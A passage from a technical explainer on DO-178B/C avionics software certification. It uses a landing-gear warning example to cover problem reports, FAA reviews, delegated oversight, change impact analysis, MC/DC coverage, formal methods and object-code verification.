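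Ada does not accept a line that mixes `and` with `or` without brackets, so the programmer of the gear warning had to choose where to put them. The two versions of the line give different answers only when the aircraft is high and the crew presses the switch, so every test at low altitude or without the switch passes with either version. TC-9 catches the mistake because its author worked from the requirement, in which the switch works at any height.

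The failed test leads to a problem report, PR-3, which describes what went wrong, which version it affects and, later, what the team did about it. Companies also use problem reports for mistakes in the records and for failures to follow the plans. To close PR-3, the programmer corrects the line, a reviewer checks it again, and a tester builds the program and repeats the tests that the change could affect. The company records each step and keeps the failed result on file with the passing one.

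### The indexes and the final summary

The Software Configuration Index lists what the company is submitting for approval, including the version of each file. A second index covers the environment, including the versions of the compiler and the test equipment, so that someone could reproduce the program years later. The company also keeps Software Configuration Management Records and Software Quality Assurance Records to show that it carried out both processes.

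Near the end of the project, quality assurance staff carry out a software conformity review. They confirm that the records are complete, that someone has dealt with every problem report, and that the team can rebuild the executable object code from the archived source code.

The last of the twenty is the Software Accomplishment Summary, in which the applicant compares what it did with what it promised in the PSAC. StrictDoc's *Software Accomplishment Summary* template has headings for the software's identification, characteristics, change history and status, and ends with a compliance statement. Under "status", the applicant lists the problem reports still open and explains any limits they place on the software. The authority can therefore approve software with known faults if it accepts the explanation.

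### What the authority receives

An applicant must submit at least three of these records: the PSAC, the Software Configuration Index and the Software Accomplishment Summary. *Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items*, a guide by the engineering company eInfochips, gives this list for DO-178C. The FAA's 2011 order lists the same three for DO-178B projects that need little oversight. For projects that need a lot, the FAA also expects the other plans and the verification results.

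The company keeps everything else and must make it available if the FAA asks. The FAA may approve the gear warning without anyone there reading the code that controls when it sounds.

Some records also become part of the type design, the legal definition of the approved product. These are the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable object code, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. Under DO-178C, the design description and source code are not part of the type design at Level D.

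A record's control category determines how tightly the company has to control it. For category 1, the company sets baselines, which are approved versions that later changes start from. It also reports problems against the record, reviews and tracks each change, and formally releases new versions. Category 2 is less strict. The company has to identify each version, protect it from unauthorised changes, and be able to retrieve it throughout the required retention period. Requirements, the executable object code and the three submitted records are in category 1 at every level from A to D. Test procedures are in category 1 at Levels A and B and in category 2 below that. Test results and problem reports are always in category 2, which makes sense for test results because a new run should produce a new record, not a revision of the old one.

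### Independence

RTCA defines independence as separation of responsibilities "which ensures the accomplishment of objective evaluation". In verification, a tool can take the place of a second person. In quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to make sure people correct problems.

At Level A, DO-178B requires independence for 22 verification objectives and three quality assurance objectives. At Level B, 11 verification objectives require it, and at Levels C and D no verification objectives do. For the gear warning at Level A, people other than the authors must check the requirements, design, code, test procedures, results and coverage. If the software were Level B, a second person would still have to compare the code with the low-level requirements, but the author of the test procedures could review them alone.

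DO-178C closes a loophole by barring programmers from writing the test cases for their own code where testing against the low-level requirements needs independence. Otherwise, a programmer who misread a requirement might repeat the mistake in the test, and the faulty code would pass.

The separation between writer and reviewer can be slight. In the drone project, Zrelli and colleagues had an independent reviewer check 16 high-level requirements against a checklist. The review form lists him as a software developer, and he is one of the report's two lead authors. He met the definition of independence because he had not drafted the requirements. He found defects, including a requirement that nobody could verify.

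Independence does not guarantee that a reviewer is competent. RTCA states that DO-178B does not cover criteria for personnel qualifications or the structure of the applicant's organisation. A developer and a reviewer who misunderstand the landing gear in the same way can still satisfy every independence requirement.

There is some evidence that careful reading by engineers is worthwhile. *Reverse Engineering Software and Digital Systems*, a study for the FAA by George Romanski of Verocel and Mike DeWalt, analysed problems reported on 13 Verocel projects totalling about 250,000 lines of code. Engineers using their judgement found 77% of the problems: 54% while analysing the software to write its missing records, 15% in formal reviews, and 8% by noticing them while working on another item. Tests and coverage analysis found most of the rest. But engineers usually read an item before they test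 it, so the tests might have found the same problems if they had come first. The data also come from a single company that sells this kind of work.

The study was about reverse engineering, in which a company writes requirements and design records from existing code. DO-178B permits this when a company upgrades older software with missing records, and 68% of survey respondents had used some form of it. The danger is that the engineer simply describes what the code does. If someone had derived HLR-7 from version 1 of the gear warning, the requirement would have limited the test switch to low altitude, and the expected result of TC-9 would have been silence.

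### The FAA's four stages of involvement

In its 2011 order, the FAA describes four software reviews, known as stages of involvement or SOIs.

| Review | When it takes place | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| SOI 1, planning | When most plans and standards are complete and the company has reviewed them | Whether following the plans would satisfy every applicable objective, and whether the software level is right |
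| SOI 2, development | When typically at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete and reviewed | Whether the team is following its plans, and whether the requirements, design and code agree |
| SOI 3, verification | When typically at least half of the verification and test data are complete and reviewed | Test cases, results, coverage and problem reports |
| SOI 4, final | After the final build, the end of verification and the conformity review | The configuration index, the accomplishment summary and any open issues |

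The reviews start early because mistakes in a process take a lot of work to fix later. If the company had planned no independent code review for the gear warning, reviewers could catch the omission at SOI 1, before anyone had written any code. If they found it only at SOI 4, the company would have to review all the code then.

Reviewers work mainly by sampling. They might pick a few requirements, such as SYS-4, and follow the links from each one through the code and tests to the results. Because they see only a sample, they are judging whether the applicant's own checks work, and they could easily miss a single error such as a wrong bracket. The FAA classes a failure to show compliance with an objective as a finding, which the applicant has to resolve. It classes a suggestion for improving the process as an observation, which the applicant can ignore.

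Before an official flight test, an FAA inspector also checks that the right software is in the aircraft. The inspector either watches someone load it or examines the manufacturing records, and confirms the part numbers, the version and an automatic check for corrupted data.

The FAA's order no longer includes the four stages. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) cut part of the chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility". *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which applies to both DO-178B and DO-178C, leaves the number and scope of reviews to the project and lists factors to consider, such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience.

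### Delegated review

The FAA delegates some of these reviews to designated engineering representatives (DERs), engineers it authorises to act on its behalf. A DER may be the applicant's employee or a consultant the applicant pays. The FAA makes the final decision on the project, but the DER may do most of the work of following it and examining the records.

The FAA's 2011 order included a scoring sheet for deciding how much to delegate. An assessor rated the project on 25 criteria, including the company's experience with DO-178B, its past software problems and the complexity of the system. The maximum total was 212 points, and a higher total meant less FAA involvement. A Level A project got high involvement unless it scored above about 130, in which case it got medium. A Level D project normally got low involvement whatever its score. The 2018 order still includes example worksheets for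 this purpose.

| FAA involvement | What the DER could do | FAA reviews |
|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly recommend approval, leaving the decision to the FAA | At least two on-site reviews recommended |
| Medium | Recommend approval of the PSAC and accomplishment summary, and approve the configuration index and other plans | At least one on-site review, with most of the work done from the office |
| Low | Recommend approval of the PSAC and approve everything else | No on-site reviews, and few or none from the office |

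Criteria about the DERs, such as their experience, autonomy and workload, accounted for 55 of the 212 points. The FAA therefore watched a project less closely when it trusted the DERs. That is reasonable if the trust is well founded, but it gave the agency fewer chances to notice when it had trusted a DER too much.

The FAA's involvement in a project also depended on the agency's resources. In the order, the FAA told its engineers to consider their other commitments and the available travel money, and warned that committing to several high-involvement projects at once might not be practical. Two equally risky projects could therefore receive different amounts of attention if one began in a busier year.

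Delegating record checks to designated engineering representatives (DERs) has practical advantages. A DER is close to the project, knows the technology and can catch a problem the day it appears, whereas an FAA engineer may visit only twice. A good DER also refuses to write plans they will later have to judge. But DERs earn their living from the companies whose records they approve, and this conflict of interest drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX accidents.

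Projects seeking equipment approval under a technical standard order get even less outside scrutiny, because DERs do not act for the FAA on them. The FAA suggests that applicants have someone with similar qualifications, often from their quality assurance or certification staff. It also noted that some applicants did not tell it about a project until they submitted the finished data.

### How a change reopens evidence

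Suppose that two years after approval the company decides the gear warning should sound below 1,000 feet instead of 800. The programmer has to change one number in the source code, but first the company does a change impact analysis to find out which evidence the change would invalidate.

The analysis starts with the trace links. SYS-4, HLR-7, LLR-7.1 and the source code all contain the old number, so they need new versions and new reviews. Test cases at 999 and 1,000 feet replace those at 799 and 800. LLR-7.2 and TC-9 stay the same, but the company may have to repeat TC-9 because the object code is new. The configuration index then needs updating, and the applicant summarises the analysis in the PSAC or the accomplishment summary, as the FAA specifies for software that moves between editions.

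The 2011 order lists more matters to analyse, including timing, memory, the flow of data between components, partitioning and maintenance requirements. Under the order, a change might affect safety if it leaves less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare, or if it forces the company to redo more than half of the analysis of how components depend on each other.

The company uses the result to classify the change as major or minor. The FAA reviews the plans for a major change. The company can make a minor change without further oversight once the agency has accepted the classification or the company's procedure for classifying changes. The classification depends more on the edit's effect than on its size. The FAA lists changes to warnings and alerts among those that could affect flight safety, so the new threshold might well be major. A rewrite of the whole routine that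 left its behaviour, timing and interfaces unchanged might be easier to justify as minor.

DO-178B warns that a new compiler version or different compiler settings can invalidate earlier tests and coverage analyses, even if the source code has not changed, because the object code may differ. The verification plan must therefore include a way to reverify the software. This gives companies a strong reason to keep the same compiler for many years, even when a newer one has fewer known faults.

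When the FAA shortened its order in 2018, it removed the chapter on change impact analysis, which it now covers more briefly in AC 20-115D. EASA kept a section on classifying changes as major or minor when it revised its own guidance.

### What compliance costs

DO-178B lists 20 kinds of data and DO-178C lists 22, but none of them is a record of hours or money. A company can therefore satisfy every objective without telling anyone outside it what the work cost.

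At Level A, someone other than the author must separately check the high-level requirement, the low-level requirements, the code, the test procedures and the results for the gear warning's single line of logic. Correcting the misplaced brackets takes a few seconds, but it also requires a problem report, a second code review, a new build and repeated tests.

The time that reviews take can also add to a project's costs. In a 2011 order, the FAA advised its staff to arrange an on-site review at least six weeks ahead and to send the report within six weeks afterwards. That comes to about 12 weeks per review, or 48 weeks if a project has all four reviews, although the team can keep working during most of that time. These totals are based on the order's administrative periods, not on measured delays at any company.

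Much of the expense does not grow in proportion to the amount of code. A company needs the same five plans and three standards for the gear warning as for a flight control system with a hundred thousand lines of code. An experienced company can reuse most of these documents on its next product. The FAA allows this if the data are unchanged and suit the new project, and if any problems in service do not affect the part being reused. A first-time applicant has to write all of them, which helps explain why small drone makers find DO-178C hard to take on.

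## Tests from requirements and structural coverage

DO-178B and DO-178C both require testers to write their tests from the requirements, as was done for TC-9, instead of from the code.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (NASA, 2001) gives the reasons for not writing tests from the code. Such tests cannot reveal something the programmer left out. If the programmer had forgotten the test switch and written `Warn := Low and not Locked;`, a tester working from that line would vary the height and the gear, see every test pass, and never press the switch. Testers who look at the code also tend to assume its actual output is correct. The 1985 edition, DO-178A, required tests based on the structure of the code but did not define how much of this testing each level needed. The committee dropped that requirement from the 1992 edition, DO-178B.

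### Normal-range and robustness tests

Normal-range test cases use the inputs and conditions expected in service, including values at the edges of each range. For the height comparison in the gear warning, good cases are 799, 800 and 801 feet. Tests at 50 and 30,000 feet would both pass even if the programmer had typed 80 instead of 800.

Robustness test cases use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a value outside its valid range or a sensor that stops responding. To test the gear warning's requirement for handling a missing height, a tester cuts off the height signal for two seconds and checks that the crew get the message that the warning is unavailable.

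According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, some companies thought robustness tests did not need to be based on requirements. In DO-178C, the committee made clear that testers derive both normal-range and robustness tests from requirements. If a tester wants to try a negative height and no requirement covers it, the team has to write the missing requirement.

Tests must cover every high-level requirement with both normal-range and robustness cases at Levels A to D, and every low-level requirement as well at Levels A to C.

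### Code that no test exercised

Tests can cover every requirement and still leave some code untested, because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, illustrates this with a program that takes three lengths and reports what type of triangle they form, if any. If the program first checks whether the lengths can form a triangle, one invalid set, such as 1, 2 and 5, exercises that check. Another programmer might classify the lengths by type first and write a separate validity check for each type. The same test then exercises only the check for three unequal sides and would miss a mistake in the check for two equal sides.

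Structural coverage analysis identifies which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. Engineers usually do this with a tool that inserts probes into the program to record what runs. Because the probes change the program, the team has to show that the probes do not hide or introduce errors, usually by running the same tests on the original program and comparing the results.

DO-178B gives four reasons why code may remain unexercised, and each calls for a different response.

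| Cause | Meaning | Example in the gear warning | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing test | The requirement exists, but the tests do not cover it fully | No test presses the test switch | Writes a test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | The code does something necessary that no requirement describes | The programmer added a branch for an invalid height | Writes the requirement, reports it to the safety assessors if it is derived, and tests it |
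| Dead code | Because of a design error, the code can never run in the aircraft, and it traces to no requirement | A check for negative heights comes after a line that has already replaced them with zero | Removes it and works out which checks to repeat |
| Deactivated code | By design, the code never runs, or runs only in some configurations | A spoken alert works only on aircraft with a particular wire connected | Shows that it cannot come on by accident, and tests it in any configuration that uses it |

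A leftover line that silences the warning above a certain speed fits none of these descriptions well. No requirement calls for it, but it can run, so it is not dead code. DO-178C uses the broader term "extraneous code" for any code that traces to no requirement, and the team has to remove that too.

The 2011 committee also moved the handling of deactivated code to an earlier stage of the project. Under DO-178C, a team plans for this code from the start, traces it to requirements and designs the mechanism that keeps it switched off. If no aircraft will ever use the code, the team may be able to develop it to a lower software level.

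A team may not close a coverage gap by writing a test from the code to run the uncovered lines. Pothon notes that a new passage in DO-178C makes clear that only requirements-based tests count. Chilenski's reason is that gaps usually point to a weakness in how the team writes requirements or chooses tests, and a test written from the code hides that weakness. The most common weakness he saw was a design decision that nobody had recorded as a derived requirement.

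### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operators such as `and`, `or` and `not`. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression made of one or more conditions. The decision in the gear warning, `(Low and not Locked) or Test`, has three conditions. Both editions use the same three measures, and the table also includes exhaustive testing for comparison.

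| Measure | What the tests have to do | Levels | Fewest tests for the gear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false, and use every entry and exit point | A, B | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Achieve decision coverage, give each condition both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | A | 4 |
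| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

Statement coverage is weak because one test, with the aircraft low and the gear unlocked, runs the whole line and passes with the brackets in either place. The team could achieve decision coverage by adding a test at 2,000 feet, where the warning should stay off. Both tests would also pass if the programmer had written `Warn := Low;`, which would sound the warning on every normal landing. A tester working properly from HLR-7 would also test with the gear locked, whatever the software level, but the coverage measurement for Level B would not show that this test was missing.

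Another objective at Levels A to C is to show that the tests exercised data coupling and control coupling, the ways one component supplies data to another or affects when it runs. For example, the gear warning depends on one routine setting `Low` before another reads it. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015), in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, described tools they had built for this analysis and for checking object code on an Airbus control system. Certification authorities accepted the method for Level A.

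### Four tests for the gear warning

In the table below, the three letters in each combination show, in order, whether the aircraft is low, the gear is not locked, and the crew is pressing the test switch (T for true, F for false). Version 1 is the code with the misplaced brackets, `Low and (not Locked or Test)`.

| Combination | Correct warning | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | On | On |
| **TTF** | On | On |
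| **TFT** | On | On |
| **TFF** | Off | Off |
| FTT | On | Off |
| **FTF** | Off | Off |
| FFT | On | Off |
| FFF | Off | Off |

The four combinations in bold satisfy MC/DC. To prove a condition, the team needs two tests in which that condition changes and the outcome changes with it:

- **Low:** TTF turns the warning on and FTF turns it off.
- **Not locked:** TTF turns it on and TFF turns it off.
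- **Test switch:** TFT turns it on and TFF turns it off.

Three pairs need only four tests because TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, Chilenski and Miller (1994) aimed to keep many of the benefits of testing every combination while the number of tests grew only linearly with the number of conditions.

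The saving in tests from MC/DC matters for a small number of very long decisions. NASA reproduces Chilenski's count of the logical expressions in Level A software from five pieces of avionics. Of about 20,000 expressions, 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

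The four tests in bold all pass on version 1, and they give its faulty code full MC/DC. A team that ran only these tests would reach complete Level A coverage without finding that the test switch does nothing above 800 feet. TC-9 (the combination FFT) would catch the fault. So would FTT, which could replace TFT in the set because it pairs with FTF to show the test switch's independent effect. Two equally valid sets of four tests therefore give different results on the same fault.

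### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The DO-178B glossary describes showing that a condition affects the outcome by changing it while holding all the others fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. In masking MC/DC, other conditions may change too, as long as the logic prevents them from affecting the outcome.

TC-9 illustrates the difference. Under unique-cause MC/DC, FFT must be paired with FFF to show that the test switch independently affects the outcome, which brings the total to five tests. Under masking MC/DC, FFT can be paired with TFF instead. The height also changes between these two tests, but it has no effect because the gear is locked in both. Four tests are therefore enough: TTF, FTF, TFF and FFT.

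Unique-cause MC/DC is impossible for some decisions. In `(A and B) or (A and C)`, DO-178B counts the two As as separate conditions, but one cannot change without the other. Masking MC/DC handles such cases. A team of specialists from the certification authorities agreed in February 2001 that masking should be acceptable for DO-178B, and the definition in DO-178C allows it.

Masking MC/DC can also take fewer than n + 1 tests. For `(A or B) and (C or D)`, unique-cause MC/DC takes five tests, but masking MC/DC needs only four: TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF. Chilenski compared the two forms on real avionics expressions and on generated ones with deliberate errors, and found almost no difference in the errors they detected. He recommended masking because it gives engineers more valid pairs to choose from.

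Under either form, the number of tests depends on how the programmer lays out the code. Suppose the gear warning takes two lines, `Danger := Low and not Locked;` followed by `Warn := Danger or Test;`. Three tests, TTF, FTF and TFT, give MC/DC for each line. They would also pass if the first line were just `Danger := Low;`. The only test with a locked gear has the test switch on, which hides the mistake unless someone also checks `Danger`. NASA warns that achieving MC/DC for each part of a split decision does not always achieve it for the whole decision. It also rejects the argument that conditions packed into the bits of a single number are arithmetic and need no MC/DC, because a company could then avoid the objective by coding everything that way.

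### Whether coverage finds faults

The NASA tutorial treats coverage as a check on whether the tests were thorough enough, and advises against comparing methods by how many errors they detect. But a gap in coverage can still lead an engineer to a fault that every test missed. Suppose the programmer had written version 1 as `(Low and not Locked) or (Low and Test)`. This code has the same fault and still passes the four tests in bold, but none of them shows the effect of the second `Low`. An engineer who went back to HLR-7 to write the missing test would press the switch at high altitude, and the warning would not sound.

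Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, worked out which simple mistakes an MC/DC test set would catch. Such a set usually catches a wrong operator, such as `or` in place of `and`. It catches a wrong variable unless the right and wrong variables have the same values in every test. They found no clear pattern for misplaced brackets, and one of their examples of a missed error is the gear warning's mistake in reverse.

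Chilenski's model gives a rough estimate of how likely tests are to catch a logic error, which he treats as code that computes the wrong function of its conditions. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Four tests check four of the eight outputs, so 16 functions pass, one of them correct. If all 255 wrong functions were equally likely, four tests would catch 240 of them, or 94%. Two tests, enough for decision coverage, would catch 75%. Real mistakes are not equally likely, however, and version 1 computes one of the 15 wrong functions that pass.

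Companies complained that the extra work found little. In a 1999 industry survey cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. Few companies published any data, so Dupuy and Leveson evaluated MC/DC on about 6,000 lines of C code that controlled the orientation of the scientific satellite HETE-2 (*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, 2000). They tested the software against its specification, measured the coverage, and wrote more tests to reach MC/DC.

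Much of the code that the first tests had missed was for handling errors. One uncovered branch led the team to a serious fault. The program had once recorded the state of the solar paddles as 0 or 1. The developers had since given each of the four paddles its own bit, but parts of the code still checked for 1. With all the paddles open, the software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The effect was too small to notice in simulation. Another added test crashed the program by selecting an invalid magnetometer. The team also removed some dead code.

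The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. It took little more effort than decision coverage would have, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle fault, and the one problem that only MC/DC revealed was not crucial. These results come from a single program, and the tests did not run on the satellite's own processor, but the work followed the order that DO-178B sets out.

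*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, studied tests that a tool generates only to reach a coverage target. The researchers used four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 copies of each system, each with one deliberate fault, such as a changed operator or variable, and discarded any copy that still behaved like the original. They used a tool to generate test suites for four coverage measures, including MC/DC, and compared each suite with a random one of the same size.

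On the four avionics systems, the suites generated for condition coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC did worse than random tests, finding up to 40.6% fewer faults when testers could see only the outputs. On the other three systems they matched or beat random tests but generally found fewer than half the faults. Coverage worked better as a supplement to random testing. Subsets of randomly generated tests, chosen to preserve coverage, sometimes found up to 13.1% more faults than random tests of equal size.

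One likely reason is that a tool can flip a condition without the effect reaching an output, as with the locked gear in the two-line version of the warning. The fourth measure, Observable MC/DC, requires the effect to reach a point where the test can detect it. Test suites generated to satisfy it generally did at least as well as random ones. Neither edition of DO-178 requires Observable MC/DC.

Studies of ordinary software have mixed results. According to Gay and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection once they controlled for the number of tests. *Metamorphic Coverage* cites two studies with conflicting results on whether branch or statement coverage better predicts fault detection.

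*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on 101,123 tests written by 11 language models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models worked mainly from the code, a practice that both editions of DO-178 forbid. When the code given to a model was correct, coverage helped somewhat in comparing models, but its correlation with bugs found was mostly below 0.2 among suites from the same model. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was an unreliable guide.

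Of these experiments, only the satellite study added coverage to tests written from a specification, as DO-178 requires. The others are mainly evidence against using coverage as a target. They support the rule that requirements come first and give an authority good reason to ask how an applicant's tests reached 100% coverage.

### Proof in place of some tests

Formal methods can check every input at once. For the gear warning, an engineer writes the low-level requirement as a mathematical statement, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every height and every state of the gear and switch. The proof would fail on version 1, and a suitable tool would report a case such as an aircraft flying high with the switch pressed. The proof cannot show that 800 feet is the right height, or that the finished computer responds within 50 milliseconds.

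DO-178B has little detail on formal methods. DO-333 describes how an applicant using DO-178C can earn certification credit for them. Proof can replace some reviews and tests, including tests of the code against its low-level requirements, but tests on the real computer are still necessary. The method has to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false, and the applicant has to justify every assumption behind the proof.

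A proof does not run the program, so there is no structural coverage to measure. The applicant must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that no output depends on an input it should not depend on, and that there is no extraneous code.

Many uses of formal methods do not go this far. Zrelli and colleagues checked their drone's requirements with Alloy, which searches only a limited number of objects. On the corrected requirements, it found no counterexample with up to five objects of each kind and reported that the assertion "may be valid". This was not a proof about the code, which they still tested and measured for coverage.

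Before DO-333 existed, Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's C code. Its engineers wrote the low-level requirements as logical conditions and used a tool called Caveat to prove that each function met them. Such a proof applies to the source code, so under DO-333 the applicant also has to show that the proven properties hold for the object code.

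## Checking object code against source code

Engineers on a DO-178 project review the source code and usually measure structural coverage on it, but the aircraft runs object code compiled from it. A compiler can add instructions that match no source statement, drop statements whose results the program never uses, or translate a correct line wrongly. The reviews and coverage figures then describe a program that differs from the one in the aircraft.

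Testing closes much of this gap, because both editions require testers to run tests on the executable object code. If the compiler turned the gear warning's 800 into 80, the test at 799 feet would fail even though the source line was correct. But a test can catch a mistake only in code that it runs, and test coverage is usually measured on the source code.

AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers and testing tools, illustrates the difficulty in *Object/Source level metrics considerations*. Its example function uses the line `if Y mod X = 0 then` to report whether one number divides another. Two tests, one where 2 divides 4 and one where 2 does not divide 5, give the function full MC/DC. On the object code, the same tests fully covered only four of the function's six lines. The compiler had added instructions to handle negative numbers and a zero divisor, and neither test reached them.

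### The rule for Level A

Paragraph 6.4.4.2b of DO-178B allows applicants to measure coverage on the source code unless the software is Level A and the compiler produces object code that does not trace directly to source statements. In that case, the applicant has to verify that object code separately and show that it is correct.

The standard's example is an array-bound check. Suppose the gear warning keeps its last five heights in an array and adds them up with the line `Total := Total + Heights (I);`. An Ada compiler normally inserts a check that `I` is between 1 and 5, with a jump to an error handler if it is not. The source line contains no decision, so a single test with `I` equal to 3 covers it fully by every measure in DO-178B. That test never triggers the jump, and it would also pass if the compiler had set the upper limit to 4.

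*Object Code Verification*, by LDRA, another company that sells testing tools, divides the applicant's task into identifying the added code and verifying its form and function by review, analysis or test. For the array, an engineer could read the object code and confirm that it compares the right variable with 1 and 5, or run the line with `I` set to 0, 1, 5 and 6.

Some projects avoid verifying the array bounds checks that a compiler adds by telling it to leave them out. This reduces the amount of object code to verify, but if an index is out of range, the program will read memory outside the array without detecting the error.

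In DO-178B, this rule is part of the paragraph on coverage analysis and has no row in the tables of objectives. Many applicants misunderstood it. The 2011 committee made verifying such code a separate objective in paragraph 6.4.4c of DO-178C, so Level A applicants now have to show compliance with it. It does not apply at Levels B to D.

The committee also widened the rule. Under DO-178B, a company that measured coverage on object code could argue that the exception did not apply to it. DO-178C applies the rule whichever form of the code the company measures, and covers extra code from "a compiler, linker, or other means", as quoted by LDRA. It defines this extra code as code that introduces branches or side effects not apparent in the source, which includes a hidden call to a library routine or an extra write to memory.

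Not everyone agrees that the rule should stop at Level A. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, examined object-oriented languages, whose compilers add far more code than those for older languages. In Java, for example, clean-up code in a `finally` block has to run however a routine ends, so the compiler may add a jump to that block at every exit. Coverage of the source shows that the block ran, but not that every exit leads to it. Chilenski and Kurtz concluded that applicants using such features should either measure coverage on both source and object code or trace object code to source code at Levels A, B and C. DO-178C kept the limit at Level A.

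### Why a compiler needs no certificate

Qualifying a compiler means producing separate evidence that it is reliable, and companies rarely do this. Under both editions, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces some required work and nobody verifies its output. On a DO-178 project, the tests verify the compiler's output.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, wrote *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019) in response to drone makers who feared they would have to replace free compilers such as GCC with expensive certified ones. The paper explains that, under DO-178C, a compiler is acceptable for a product once the applicant has satisfied all the verification objectives for that product. This acceptance does not extend to the next product. Many applicants have used GCC on Level A projects. The forum suggests that the drone makers' misunderstanding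 comes from other standards, such as IEC 61508 on the safety of electronic systems, which highly recommends certified tools.

This arrangement suits compilers because they are very large. GCC has millions of lines of code, and no avionics company could produce requirements, reviews and tests for all of them. Checking the object code for one product is a much smaller job.

The exemption does not cover code that comes with the compiler and ends up in the aircraft. For example, the compiler may implement a large copy as a call to a memory routine in its library. That routine is part of the executable object code, so it must meet the same objectives as the rest of the software.

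### The CAST-12 method, step by step

The usual way to find untraceable code comes from CAST-12, a 2002 paper on tracing source code to object code. Its publisher, the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), was an international group of regulators that first met in November 1990 to coordinate the authorities' comments on the draft of DO-178B. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance. CAST has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the older papers from its website.

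Companies still follow the method. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) applies it to one of the company's own compilers, and its 545 pages give a good idea of the work involved. The steps are as follows:

1. List the language features that the project's code standard allows, and write a short sample of source code for each. AdaCore worked through the Ada 2012 reference manual section by section.
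2. Compile the samples with the exact compiler version and options that the project will use. AdaCore used version 7.4.3 of its GNAT Pro High-Integrity compiler for a PowerPC processor, with modest optimisation and the language's built-in checks turned off.
3. Compare each sample with its object code, looking especially for jumps and calls that the source does not contain.
4. Classify the object code. It is directly traceable if its structure matches the source, so that tests covering the source also cover the object code. Otherwise it is untraceable.
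5. Verify the untraceable code. AdaCore wrote requirements for what the added instructions should do, wrote tests from those requirements, ran them, and checked that the tests had exercised the added instructions.
6. Repeat the analysis if the compiler version, the options or the permitted language features change.

The method saves work because a result for one construct covers every line that uses it. The gear warning needs only samples of comparisons, logical operators and assignments, and a flight control program with a hundred thousand lines may need only a few hundred samples. The weakness is that the method assumes the compiler will treat a construct the same way in the real program as in the sample.

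### What AdaCore found

AdaCore wrote 344 samples and carried out 48 additional verifications of untraceable code. Every test gave the expected result. Some of the clearest examples of untraceable code involve integer arithmetic.

| Source code | What the compiler added |
|---|---|
| `A * B` and `A / B` | No branches |
| `A rem B` (remainder), numbers of either sign | A branch for the case where B is −1 |
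| `A rem B`, numbers that cannot be negative | No branches |
| `A mod B`, numbers of either sign | Four conditional branches, for the case where B is −1 and for the signs of A and B |
| A shift of an 8-bit number to the left or right | A branch for shifts of eight places or more, where the result has to be zero |

The branch for −1 guards against an overflow. The smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648, and dividing it by −1 gives a number one larger than the type can hold. The processor must divide to find a remainder, so the compiled code skips the division when B is −1 and returns zero. AdaCore wrote this as a requirement and tested it with 83 and with the smallest integer. A tester working from an aircraft function's requirements would have little reason to try either case, and the source coverage figures would not show the omission.

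The rows for `rem` show that the same operator can produce different object code for different types of number. The compiler also fills an array in one of two ways, depending on the array's range, and its method for a `case` statement depends on the values in the statement. AdaCore examined both ways of filling an array, but it makes the compiler and knows where to look. An avionics company analysing a compiler it had bought might write one sample and see only the simpler form.

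Eleven of the samples combined several language features, and none of them revealed a new kind of untraceable code. But one combination shows how much a comparison of structures can overlook. Its source has two nested loops, and the inner one adds the same two numbers to a running total on each pass. The compiler replaced those additions with a single multiplication and left the inner loop only counting. AdaCore classed the object code as equivalent, and the loops do match, although the multiplication has no counterpart in the source. An engineer comparing source and object code line by line would have to work out why the multiplication gives the right answer.

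Stronger optimisation makes the comparison harder still. In a GCC mailing list thread, *source code to object code tracetability*, an engineer asked how to list all the constructs needed to trace code compiled at `-O2`, which optimises more than AdaCore's `-O1`. Someone replied that some source constructs disappear from the object code at that setting because nothing uses their results.

AdaCore has a commercial interest in a clean result for its own compiler. It warns that the published document is a technical example and that nobody should use it as is to certify a critical system.

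### Three tests that take every branch

Some applicants have proposed measuring coverage on the object code instead of the source code. A tool can then record which machine instructions run without adding probes to the program, and the programming language matters little.

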